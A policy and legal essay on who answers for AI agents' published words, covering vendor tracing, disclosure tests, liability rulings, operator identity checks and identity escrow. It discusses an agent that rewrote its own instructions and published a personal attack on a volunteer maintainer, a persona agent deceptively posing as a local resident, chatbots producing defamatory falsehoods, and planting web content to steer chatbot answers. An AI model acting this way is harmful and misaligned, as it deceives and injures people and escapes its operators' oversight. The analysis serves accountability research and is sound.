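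**Privacy.** To find one operator, a vendor has to scan the sessions of every customer who was active in the window, some of whom will be discussing their health or a legal problem. Software does the scanning, but staff would have to review the flagged sessions, which at the rates above could mean 130 conversations or more per request. Chocron and colleagues answer that, unlike a universal identifier, their protocol doesn't require all operators to register or reveal their identities continuously. Content credentials raise a similar concern about exposure. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that C2PA's own assessment of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech.

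A government could plant canaries in replies to an agent that criticises it, then ask the vendor to identify the account behind the agent. To limit this risk, Chocron and colleagues would accept requests only from vetted authorities, record each one, and have the vendor review it before disclosing a name. Their protocol depends on an honest vendor and an accountable authority. Accountability is least certain when the authority answers to the official whom the agent has criticised. Requiring a court to approve each disclosure would be a stronger safeguard. American state courts similarly ask for a well-supported defamation claim before unmasking an anonymous poster.

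## Who should count as the author of an agent's words

When a post is traced to a person, that person may reply that they never ordered, wrote or read it. MJ Rathbun's operator said this about the attack on Scott Shambaugh. Whether it is a good reply depends on what connects a person to words a model chose. The older disclosure laws base that connection on money, instructions or approval, and each can serve as a test for agents.

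### Payment, direction and adoption

**Payment.** *A person is responsible for an agent's words if they supplied money, or something else of value, to configure it, run it or distribute what it writes.* Sponsor identification and donor disclosure rules work roughly this way, although many count only fees for placement. If the money passed through intermediaries, the test traces it to the original source. This works well for identifying a property developer behind a front group. It adds no information about a hobbyist whose only expense is a vendor's monthly bill, and it can hold donors responsible even if they didn't know a group ran agents.

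**Direction.** *A person is responsible for an agent's words if they asked for the course of speech that the words carry out, whether they asked an operator or wrote the request into the configuration.* This test comes from foreign agent registration, where a request can be enough. Applying it to a configuration is an extension and needs a limit, because almost any post could count as carrying out an instruction like "be interesting". A workable limit is to hold the person responsible only if somebody who read the instruction beforehand would have expected posts of this kind, on this subject and taking this side.

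**Adoption.** *A person is responsible for an agent's words if they knew what the words were when they published them, or found out later and left them up when they could have removed them.* Candidates adopt an advertisement when they state their approval on air. Leaving words up has also long been a basis for liability. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeals court held that a jury could hold a tavern's owners responsible for an insult about a woman written on the wall of the men's toilet, because the bartender had not removed it after her husband complained.

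The tests agree about simple set-ups and come apart as the operator's instructions get looser:

| Set-up | Payment | Direction | Adoption | Who should answer for the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign's agent sends a fixed script | The campaign and its large donors | The campaign | The campaign, which approved the script | The campaign, as author |
| A firm runs "Emma", a persona told to win support for rezoning | The developer who hired the firm | The developer and the firm | Nobody, for messages that no one reads | The developer and the firm |
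| A hobbyist's agent rewrites its own instructions | The hobbyist | The hobbyist at first, then less and less | Nobody until the hobbyist reads the post | The hobbyist, but not as author |
| A company's chatbot repeats material that somebody planted online | Whoever paid for the planted pages | The sponsor and its contractor, for the pages | The chatbot company, once it knows | The sponsor for the pages, the company for the answer |

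The scripted text is easy to attribute because the campaign is its author in Goffman's full sense. The tests would still distinguish the campaign from a volunteer who wrote a script unasked and sent it at their own expense. The campaign becomes responsible for the volunteer's words only if it uses them.

Adoption identifies almost no author for Emma's messages, because nobody reads most of them. Payment and direction still identify the developer and the firm, so both should have to disclose that they are behind everything she writes about rezoning. The case is harder if Emma falsely tells a neighbour that a councillor took bribes, because the developer asked only for someone to argue its side. The duty to disclose doesn't depend on fault, so it should cover that message too. Whether the developer owes the councillor money is a matter for liability law.

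When an agent can edit its own instructions, the operator's direction is a weaker reason to treat the operator as the author, because the model may have written the instruction behind a given post. According to The Shamblog, Rathbun's persona file included an instruction to tell its user whenever it changed the file. An operator who gets such a notice and does nothing has arguably adopted the new instruction, but one who doesn't read the notices has directed the agent only in the sense of letting it run.

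When a sponsor plants material for chatbots to repeat, the sponsor and the speaker are different parties. Clock Tower X promised in its contract to influence chatbots' answers, so its client paid for that result as well as for websites. But nobody asked the chatbot companies for anything. They were more like the Tenet commentators, who repeated a backer's preferences without knowing about the backer. A chatbot that quotes a page and names its sponsor is passing on somebody else's speech. If it blends the page into an answer in its own voice, the company behind it has a weaker claim to be a bystander.

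### What liability law adds

Disclosure rules reveal who is behind a message, but liability law determines who pays when the message does harm. Courts have already had to apply liability law to words that no human at the company wrote.

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others. The standard American summary of it, the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, because a program is not a person who can hold rights and owe duties. On this view, an operator cannot shift responsibility to the program. Contract law reaches a similar result by statute. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites a Connecticut law under which software can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed the terms.

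The best-known ruling on a chatbot's words is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The page it linked to ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund, and argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot.

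The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, thought this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, which he described as "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a fixed page. He awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

*Moffatt* is often cited for more than it decided. Rivers found Air Canada liable because it had failed to take the reasonable care it owed Moffatt as a customer, not because it was automatically liable for whatever its chatbot produced. Someone who reads an agent's comment on a forum is usually not a customer of the agent's operator. The decision also doesn't bind courts.

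Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of the bill, found no case in which a defendant had won with that defence, so the law is mostly a precaution. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a trade group, feared that the bill would exclude any evidence of how an AI behaved. The final text lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that others share the fault.

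Under the statute, MJ Rathbun's operator could therefore not argue in a California court that the agent acted on its own. The operator could still make nearly the same argument in terms of foreseeability, by saying that nobody would have expected a coding assistant to publish a personal attack. A plaintiff still has to show that the human did something wrong.

### Suits over false statements

Most of the recent lawsuits over AI-written falsehoods are against companies whose own chatbots produced them.

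In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google in Delaware Superior Court over 22 statements by its AI tools, including false accounts of sexual assault accusations and criminal convictions. Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case on July 24, 2026. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the ruling could leave Google liable for its chatbot's output, but Adams did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for its motion to dismiss that it can.

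The parties treat Starbuck as a public figure, so he must prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Because Google is a company, he must trace that state of mind to the people responsible for the publication. Starbuck alleges that he sent Google's lawyers two notices, in July and August 2025, and that all 22 statements came afterwards. Adams held that knowing about the problem and not correcting it could support a finding of malice.

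OpenAI won a similar case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in Georgia in 2025. The court ruled after the parties had exchanged evidence, which showed that OpenAI had warned users about errors but did not show that anyone there had reason to expect this falsehood. Together, these facts suggest that notice matters a great deal. James Keene also relies on notice in his suit against Google. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that Google's AI summaries kept making false claims about him, such as that he was serving a life sentence, long after he complained. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, describes another suit against Google, by a company that says it lost customers over a fabricated statement and wants more than $100 million. A federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026.

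A Munich court went further on May 28, 2026, holding Google directly liable for AI summaries that linked the plaintiffs to an alleged fraud scheme, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. The court reasoned that the summaries gave an independent answer, organised unlike any single source, and that the cited pages didn't support several of their claims. *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* reports that the court rejected Google's argument that users know to check AI answers. Security Management adds that the judges denied free speech protection to the output because an algorithm had produced it, and that Google planned to appeal.

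None of these cases concerns an operator's persona, but operators can learn two things from them. Accuracy warnings helped OpenAI, but they don't help an operator whose agent poses as a neighbour called Emma. The notices that matter so much in *Starbuck* work only if the victim can reach a responsible person, and Shambaugh could not. An operator who tells an agent to handle complaints should count as having received them. Otherwise, operators could always avoid knowing about complaints by refusing to read them.

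### Intentions

Libel of a public figure, fraud and criminal violations of the Foreign Agents Registration Act all depend on what somebody knew or intended. Ayres and Balkin worry that people could therefore escape liability by acting through software, which has no intentions. They propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, and hold the people who design and use it to objective standards such as reasonable care. In their view, nobody should owe less care because they used an AI instead of a human representative.

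For ordinary users of a chatbot, Ayres and Balkin would mostly keep the existing rules of defamation, because a person still decides what to prompt and whether to publish. They would treat a prompt designed to produce damaging material about a public figure, true or not, as actual malice. Their scheme fits a publishing agent less well, because the operator decides what to prompt once, in general terms, and leaves the decision to publish to the software.

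Comparing the agent with a human helper doesn't settle the matter either. An employer is generally liable for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even if nobody ordered it, while a client is generally not liable for harm done by an independent contractor. Rathbun, with its five-word instructions, looks more like a contractor. But the contractor rule is tolerable because the victim can sue the contractor, and nobody can sue Rathbun.

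Making the agent a legal person would not fill that gap. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations and Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An agent with legal status but no such officeholder could be sued, but there would be no person for the law to hold responsible. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, likewise think that attributing an AI's conduct to people achieves the practical aims of personhood proposals.

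### The post that nobody read

Suppose that Rathbun's operator told the truth. They neither ordered the attack nor saw it before it went out.

The case for holding the operator responsible starts with control over the set-up. The operator set up the agent, its accounts and its blog, and could have required approval for every post, or only for posts that named a person. The operator also benefited, having wanted the experiment and read the blog to follow it. A campaign likewise benefits when it gets votes from conversations it never reads. Unlike Shambaugh, the operator could also stop the agent at any time. The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why. The post stayed up after the agent apologised for it.

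On the other side, the operator intended none of this, and punishing people for intentions they didn't have is unfair, however the words were produced. The output was also hard to predict. Rathbun's persona file was blunt, but one commentator quoted on The Shamblog called it "a very tame configuration", and Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack like this one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepts in *AB 316* (2025) that autonomous systems can behave in ways their users could not foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply rules about blame to such cases.

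*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence law, argues that opacity and unpredictability should not excuse a defendant merely because the exact path to the harm was novel. The article is about physical injury, but its argument also applies to agents' speech. It is enough for an operator to foresee that an agent told to hold strong opinions, never back down and blog often may sooner or later write something false about a real person, even if the operator did not foresee an essay about a matplotlib maintainer. That risk was less obvious in February 2026 than it is now, so later operators will find it harder to claim surprise.

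The worry about hobbyists is more serious. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a threats case, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the speaker had some understanding that the statements were threatening, because fear of an objective standard leads people to censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin reply that software can't be chilled. That is true of the model, but the person running it may have no lawyer or insurance and may switch the agent off rather than risk a lawsuit. Still, a rule about unread posts leaves hobbyists free to publish anything they have read, and they can reduce their risk with little effort by approving posts about named people, checking the blog every day or two and taking down mistakes.

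Rules should separate responsibility from authorship. An operator who did not read a post before the agent published it should have to correct or remove it, and pay for harm caused by careless configuration or supervision. But a court should not treat the words as proof of what the operator believed or intended. To convict an operator of fraud, prosecutors would need evidence from the instructions, the payments or the operator's conduct after reading the post. A disclosure on an agent's account should therefore state who runs the account, not who wrote its posts. Hobbyists can be held responsible without having to give up their anonymity before anything has gone wrong.

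Gervais and Nay's version of this separation keeps status, attribution and governance apart, according to the law firm Jones Walker. They would also let courts treat an AI's conduct as intentional for particular purposes, after weighing a set of factors. This seems risky when a hobbyist hasn't read the agent's post, because a court could treat the hobbyist as malicious when they were only careless.

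A malicious operator can exploit the split answer. Somebody who wants to smear a rival could write a combative persona, point it at the rival's forum, turn off notifications and plead carelessness. The post itself won't reveal the plan, as Zerhoudi and colleagues argued about posts in general. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, would judge each party by what a reasonably informed person in its role should have anticipated, so that nobody gains by choosing to stay ignorant. American courts also treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. An operator who turned off notifications because of what they expected to find in them should not benefit from the split.

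### When the model vendor should share responsibility

A vendor that only hosts a model for an operator is like a printer. It serves many customers and doesn't choose what they argue about, so hosting alone should not make it responsible for an agent's words. That changes if the vendor publishes the words itself, knows about the harm they cause, or was careless in designing the model.

A company that presents a model's answers to the public under its own name is their publisher, as the Munich court held. In the United States, Section 230 may shield a company from claims about content that others create. According to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), the court in *Bouck* let claims against a social media platform continue on the theory that its AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. The ruling was preliminary and binds no other court.

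Knowledge is harder to establish for a vendor than for an operator because of the observability gap. A vendor can't identify the customer from a reader's screenshot, but it can from a canary match. After a match, the vendor knows what the account is doing and can cut it off. If it keeps serving the account without a good reason, such as a police request, it should share responsibility for what follows.

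Ayres and Balkin would treat a badly designed model like a defective product. The companies that train, adapt and host it would each owe care suited to their role, including testing, filters and updates. Rathbun's case supports giving the vendor some share of the responsibility, because a fairly tame persona file was enough for a model to write an attack on a named volunteer. The model contributes more to a harm when the operator has to do less to produce it.

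Hu and colleagues offer a formula for dividing the blame. A party's causal contribution is the probability of the harm as things happened, minus the probability if that party had made neutral choices:

κ = Pr(harm | what happened) − Pr(harm | the same, with the party's choices neutralised)

If a party should have foreseen the harm, its share of the blame is proportional to how much its choices raised the chance of that harm. If not, its share is zero. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of defaming somebody in a given month. A neutral persona file from the operator would alone have cut the chance to 2%, and a better filter from the vendor would alone have cut it to 5%. The operator contributed 8 percentage points and the vendor 5, so they share the blame 8 to 5 if both should have foreseen the harm.

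The formula has two practical problems. First, nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so Hu and colleagues suggest estimating them from execution records and by replaying the agent with one thing changed. Second, they assign the remainder to institutions, such as regulators and standards bodies, that could have prevented the harm and did not, but the formula doesn't fix the size of that remainder. A court could therefore use it to compare an operator with a vendor, but not to calculate either one's percentage. The formula is more useful as a list of the evidence to collect, especially the persona file, the vendor's filter settings and the logs.

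A developer that releases a model for anyone to download can test it beforehand, but can't close an operator's account or respond to a complaint afterwards. An operator who runs such a model privately therefore also takes on the supervision a vendor would otherwise provide, and has less excuse for not reading what the agent posts.

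## Which operator requirements would survive known workarounds

Deciding who should answer for an agent's words helps only if somebody can find that person. A disclosure duty survives if it still produces the name of somebody responsible, by the payment, direction or adoption test, under four conditions:

1. The operator doesn't cooperate. It omits the label, files nothing and answers no questions.
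2. An intermediary stands between the operator and whoever paid or gave the orders.
3. Somebody copies, crops or rewords the text.
4. The enforcer is slow, or favours one side.

The first condition rules out any duty that only the operator can perform. Someone else, such as a phone company, model vendor or contractor, must already have the operator's name when the search begins. The name must also belong to the actual operator, since someone paid to lend their identity to an account is easy to identify but bears little responsibility.

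### Seven evasions, eight duties

Public records of the three older regimes show seven recurring ways around them:

- Shell intermediaries: RT paid Tenet Media through companies in three countries.
- Deliberate ignorance: a radio station may accept a buyer's answer without checking it.
- Staying under thresholds: Arizona committees can report that their money came in gifts too small to itemise.
- Leaving the legal definition: a campaign pays an influencer to post, instead of paying a platform to place the post.
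- Acting from abroad: the two people charged over Tenet are in Moscow.
- Losing the label in redistribution: a chatbot repeats a page without the footer that names its sponsor.
- Ending the relationship before enforcement: after *Wynn*, a civil court in Washington can't order somebody to register for past work.

The table rates eight duties by whether each would still reveal the name of a responsible party if the operator did only what a rule could force it to do. Most of these duties have never applied to AI agents, so the ratings are judgments based on how the older rules have performed.

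| Duty | Shells | Ignorance | Under threshold | Outside definition | Abroad | Label lost | Early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am an AI" label | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Operator's name on the message | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Public registry | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Identity checks and logs at model vendors | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
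| Account verification by platforms | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Reporting up the chain | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Original-source records | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Presumption that the account holder is responsible | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |

No duty gets a "yes" against shells or against operators abroad, so any workable scheme has to combine several.

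An AI label never attributes speech to anyone, even when everyone complies, because it contains no name. It may still be worth having for people who don't know they are talking to a machine.

A rule that requires the operator's name on each message depends on the operator to obey it, and a front group can satisfy it with a pleasant name. Against an unwilling operator, the rule is useful mainly because a missing name is evidence. If a paid campaign text has no name on it, a voter can see and report the violation, and an investigator can open a case without judging the opinion in the text. But an unsigned text from an unpaid volunteer looks the same, so a missing name justifies little more than asking who sent the message.

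A public registry works well for firms that register. Reporters eventually used filings under the Foreign Agents Registration Act to reconstruct most of the chain behind "Friends for Peace". But a registry misses operators who never file, and it is poorly suited to listing individual agents. Otsuka and colleagues point out that people can copy a model and run many instances at once. They cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities (the accounts and keys that software uses), which found that non-human identities outnumbered human ones by 144 to 1. A register of operators would be much shorter than a register of agents and would go out of date more slowly.

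### Identity checks at model vendors

Banks must verify their customers' identities before opening an account, a practice called "know your customer". BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes two versions for AI. Cloud companies could check the developers who rent their chips, or AI companies could check the people who use their models.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed customer checks as a way for the US government to oversee the most capable models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed customer identification rules for cloud providers, with reports when foreigners use the providers' computers to train a large model. Lawfare notes that the draft also covered resellers, which buy cloud services and sell them on. This would matter for agents too, since a vendor's customer is often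 a reseller. But both proposals were concerned with training models, which an operator does not do when paying a few dollars a day to run a persona.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines individual calls to a model, where the operator does appear. All four large vendors Ansari reviewed authenticate accounts and can trace requests to those accounts, but this is less than knowing a customer's legal identity. Account tracing was relevant to six of the twelve combinations of adversary skill and role that he assessed. He rated it adequate against two of the six, partly adequate against two and inadequate against two.

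Some vendors check identity documents. According to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese article about identity checks on ChatGPT, OpenAI has required organisations since April 2025 to verify with a physical government ID before they can use its advanced models. Each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. An operator who wanted 100 verified organisations within 90 days would therefore need 100 people's IDs, which makes fake customers harder to create but not impossible.

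Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for "a few use cases" that require a photo ID and possibly a live selfie. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that, according to a company spokesman, the policy applies to a small subset of flagged accounts and lets their owners appeal. An operator whose account looks ordinary, or who uses a cheaper model, may never have to show ID.

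As a legal duty, the proposal would need four parts:

- The vendor verifies the legal name behind every account that can run an agent, with no exemption for small spenders.
- A customer that resells access, or runs agents for clients, must declare this and keep its own verified list.
- The vendor keeps the link between account and name for several years after the account closes.
- The vendor answers lawful tracing requests by a deadline.

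The second part matters because a verified customer may be a texting firm with forty clients, and the vendor's record identifies only the firm.

Besides keeping the name, the vendor has to work out which customer sent a particular message, which requires logs. Ansari found that these expire quickly. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can arrange for it to retain nothing. Google's standard period is 90 days. Under either default, logs of the earliest "Friends for Peace" conversations would have expired months before a filing linked them to SparkFire.

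Keeping all text for years would solve that problem but sacrifice the privacy of every customer who asks a model about an illness or a lawsuit. A better compromise is to keep names for years and text for weeks, and to require vendors to preserve the relevant logs as soon as they receive a credible complaint. Hospitals and law firms that need zero retention could keep it if they certified that they don't use the account to message the public. A false certification would then be a violation in itself, even without the logs.

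Vendor checks can't reach operators who run downloaded models, however the rule is drafted, because those operators aren't any vendor's customers. The table's "partly" for vendor checks in the column on legal definitions is therefore generous. The rating is not lower because these checks, unlike election or foreign agent rules, apply whatever the agent writes about.

### What happened with telephones

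Telephone companies already have duties like these. FCC rules require the company where a call originates to take "affirmative, effective" measures to know its customers, but the FCC wrote in 2026 that some companies "do not do enough". On April 30 it proposed replacing this general duty with a requirement to verify specific details, including a customer's name and physical address, before providing service. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026) adds that the proposal includes penalties for each illegal call, and that the FCC asks whether companies using effective automated checks should get some protection from liability. DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive "know your customer" obligations for originating providers* (2026) reports that companies would check again if something looked suspicious and keep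 the records for four years after the customer leaves. The records would then still be available in most cases where a customer leaves early.

The more useful precedent is traceback, in which investigators follow a call back from one phone company to the next. Every company has to answer a request within 24 hours. In November 2026 the FCC blocked eight companies that had ignored several requests and gave all other providers two days to stop accepting their traffic, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). Keith's *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (2026) reports that the agency has removed more than 1,400 companies from its database since January 2025.

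Unlike most disclosure rules, traceback doesn't require the operator's cooperation, and a phone company that shields the operator loses its connection to the rest of the phone network. Traceback also doesn't depend on the words spoken, so an operator can't evade it by rewording them.

The 1,400 removals show how often the FCC punished companies, not how often it found callers. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (2026) reports that years of such measures have reduced some caller ID faking but have not fully stopped scam calls, particularly those that use the same shell and foreign evasions, coming from overseas or through chains of resold numbers. The proposal for stricter identity checks also covers voice calls but not texts.

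### Platforms, contractors and donors

Social media companies could verify every account holder, as phone companies verify who holds a number. This would cover free accounts, unpaid speech and any subject, so platform verification does better in the table than most other duties. It works less well for copied speech, because a screenshot may show the account name but a pasted paragraph will not.

Identity checks are hard to target because a platform usually can't tell which accounts belong to agents. It would have to check everyone, including people who have never used an agent and have good reasons not to give a company their passport. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) would avoid this by requiring credentials only from agents. People acting for themselves would face no new checks, but neither would an agent posing as a human, which is the kind of agent the rule is meant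 to catch. A middle course is to verify an account only when it shows strong signs of automation or shares an operator with many others, though this would mistakenly subject some people with unusual behavior to checks.

A requirement to report up the chain is aimed at deliberate ignorance. Anyone hired to message the public for someone else would have to ask who the client is, get a signed statement and pass it to the next contractor. Section 507 of the Communications Act already requires something similar for payola. Liability can also lead people to ask, even without a specific duty to do so. Brown expects that if the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act reaches whoever "directs" a bot, companies that hire data-gathering vendors will want to know much more about the vendors' methods.

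Original-source records add information about where the money came from. They help most when a statement is false, because an invented client doesn't send real payments. Their weakness is still the spending threshold, which a cheap persona campaign may never reach.

A presumption against the account holder takes effect only after a vendor, platform or phone company has identified that person. The holder is then presumed responsible for what the account published unless they show that someone stole the account or name whoever directed the speech. Never having asked who the client was is no longer a defence, so acting as a front becomes riskier. The presumption should apply only in civil disclosure cases and should not count as evidence of what the holder intended.

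### The same campaign, run twice

Suppose a property developer wants a town to approve a rezoning measure and pays a consultancy $400,000. The consultancy pays a marketing firm $300,000, and the marketing firm pays a texting firm $200,000 to run "Emma", an AI agent that texts 50,000 voters and claims to live nearby. Emma runs on a hosted model, and none of its messages names anybody. The texts start 21 days before the vote.

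Suppose the town is in a state with the strongest combination of duties. Paid campaign texts must name the payer. Phone companies and model vendors know their customers and must answer within a day. Each contractor holds signed statements and payment records covering the whole chain, and has five days to produce them. The presumption applies to whoever holds the number. If the regulator does nothing for three days, a complainant can take the request to a judge.

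| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Emma's first texts go out |
| 4 | A voter complains and attaches a screenshot |
| 5 | The phone company names the texting firm, and the model vendor freezes the firm's logs |
| 10 | The texting firm hands over statements naming the marketing firm, the consultancy and the developer |
| 21 | The vote |

Voters could know the developer's name eleven days before they vote, but only if the texting firm holds statements for the entire chain. If each contractor knew only its own client, the investigator would need five days for each of the three steps and reach the developer on day 20. One refusal, like the one that sent California to court in 2012, would delay the answer until after the vote.

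If the texting firm refuses instead, it is still responsible for the speech, and the public has had its name since day 5. Investigators then have to get the developer's name from bank records, which takes longer. If the marketing firm has invented a client, the texting firm passes on a false name in good faith, but the marketing firm's $300,000 came from the consultancy, so the payment still leads investigators there. Rewording doesn't matter, because the phone number identifies the customer. A partisan regulator can delay the complainant by three days and make them pay a court fee. A judge who shares the regulator's loyalties could do more harm, and no rule about operators will prevent that.

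In the second run, the texting firm downloads a model and uses it on its own computers. Days 5 and 10 don't change, since Emma still needs a phone number and her operator still gets paid. But the vendor no longer has an independent copy of the instructions, so if the firm deletes Emma's persona file, nobody may be able to prove that somebody told her to claim she was a neighbour. Canary tracing is no longer available either. The presumption is most useful here, because the firm has to answer for texts from its number whatever the missing file said.

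Self-hosting weakens attribution more on a social network where anyone can open an account without verification. Neither a vendor nor a platform then holds a verified name, so the day 5 step never happens. Investigators could trace the developer only through payments, and they would first need a reason to examine the developer's books. When the model is self-hosted, attribution therefore depends on who controls delivery.

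If the texting firm is abroad and buys resold numbers, the trace reaches the reseller. The reseller can either identify its customer or lose its connection, the same choice phone companies now face for calls. Either way the texts stop, but the public may learn only a foreign company's name. The developer would still be exposed if it or any of its American contractors kept accurate financial records.

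### Costs

The greatest harm from vendor checks is the loss of anonymity, which falls mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. Margaret McIntyre could buy paper without showing identification. Under vendor checks, a nurse who uses an agent to criticise her hospital would have to give her legal name to a company, although not to her readers. Wallstreetcn reports that some users reacted to OpenAI's checks by talking of switching to local models. Local models make vendor checks weaker against hostile operators, but they also give the nurse a lawful way to avoid the checks. That is a reason not to ban self-hosting to catch a few more campaigns.

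Small operators can afford a signed form more easily than a lawyer. A good way to protect them is to limit chain reporting to people who run agents for somebody else, so that a hobbyist with no client has nothing to report. Operators couldn't easily avoid this rule by splitting payments, because 250 small contracts are still contracts with clients. Under exacting scrutiny, a state would probably still need to exempt tiny jobs, but it could add up all the work done for the same client before applying the exemption.

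Each power a regulator gains makes selective enforcement worse. An official who can demand names from vendors, for example, can use that power to identify critics. A requirement to act on every complaint above a certain size, as in Arizona, limits favouritism towards friends but does little to protect opponents, since government supporters can flood the regulator with complaints about them. Requiring court approval for each release of a name protects opponents better.

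Geudens (2026) argues in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* that compulsory identity checks build the stores of data that criminals want. His example is a breach in Flanders that exposed about 1.2 million residents and municipal employees. The data came from a company that serves recycling centres, so the breach is a better argument against storing data on central servers than against identity checks in particular. But a vendor that holds passport scans still faces the risk of theft. SC Media notes that users have criticised Persona, the firm that checks documents for Anthropic, over how it retains data. Vendors could reduce the risk by deleting the scan and keeping the verified name and a record of the check.

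### Identity held in confidence

An alternative is to verify operators' identities but keep their names hidden until a court requests them. Lawyers and cryptographers call this identity escrow. It would tell readers less than a name on the message would, but a victim would have someone to sue.

China has built a national version for agents, and He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe it. They work for organisations involved in it, and they wrote before the public launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026, so they report no results from use. They are unusually frank about its faults. The system works like this:

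1. A person proves their identity once, with a face scan, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security.
2. The service sends a reference number for that person, without the name, to the State Information Center, an institution under China's economic planning agency.
3. The Center links the number to each agent the person registers and gives the agent a credential.
4. When a website asks for it, the agent uses the credential to prove that a verified person is behind it. The website keeps the proof but doesn't learn who the person is.
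5. To trace an agent, a legal authority compels the Center to hand over the number, then compels the Ministry to match it to a name.

The Ministry knows the name and the Center knows the agent, but neither knows both. Registration is voluntary under current law, though pressure to register will grow if more websites require a credential. Companies use a separate register because their identities are mostly public.

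He and colleagues accept that both institutions belong to one state, and that a government able to compel both can identify anyone. No technical measure prevents an improper request. The person doesn't learn of the trace, and no single body can audit the whole process, because joining the two sets of records would recreate the link that separating them is meant to prevent. He and colleagues also expect pressure to extend tracing from serious crime to minor offences. The Center can see all of a person's agents under the same number and can technically revoke their credentials, although the rules require a formal request from an authorised agency.

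The system may also identify the wrong person. Someone could pay a stranger to pass the face scan, and because the check happens only once, the stranger could then register any number of agents, all of which would be traced to the stranger. He et al. assume that a market in such people will appear, as it has wherever real-name registration exists. A presumption of responsibility would give the stranger a strong reason to name the payer, which escrow alone does not.

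Such a system would also make it harder for victims to identify an operator. To find out who ran MJ Rathbun, Scott Shambaugh would have needed to persuade an authority to open a case. Platforms would find it harder to keep out a person who returned with a new agent, since they would see a new identity each time.

He and colleagues propose a test for whether escrow is appropriate. Escrow protects the people who run agents well when companies are the greater threat to them, because companies never see their names, but it is dangerous when the state is the greater threat. They conclude that nobody should use escrow where courts can't credibly restrain the tracing authority, and they leave open whether China's courts can.

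Arbel and colleagues propose a version for the American legal system. Every agent taking economically significant actions would have to operate through a registered entity with identifiable human owners, which they call an A-corp. The agent would present a credential, and the business or platform dealing with it would have to verify that credential but would not ordinarily see the owner's name, though investigators could require it. They compare this to a card payment, where the shop knows the card is valid and the bank knows whose it is.

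Arbel and colleagues would make this compulsory, for reasons that match the history of disclosure rules. A stranger harmed by an agent has no chance to check its credentials beforehand, and a dishonest agent can present false ones. Some businesses prefer not to know whom they deal with, and others want to avoid the expense of finding out. The proposal would therefore make businesses that fail to verify share liability. However, it is designed for transactions, and an agent that argues about zoning isn't selling anything. Extending the proposal to political speech would raise the hardest constitutional questions, and a registered owner could still be a front unless somebody checked who gave the agent its orders.

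For public speech, a narrower design might work. An operator who runs several accounts would show a code instead of a name. All of the operator's accounts on one platform would share the same code, so readers could see that 300 apparent neighbours were one operator. The code would be different on every other platform, so nobody could use it to track the operator across platforms. This borrows the idea behind China's reference numbers, which differ for each organisation that checks an identity. A court could order the name released after seeing evidence of a specific violation and, unless secrecy was essential, after hearing from the operator.

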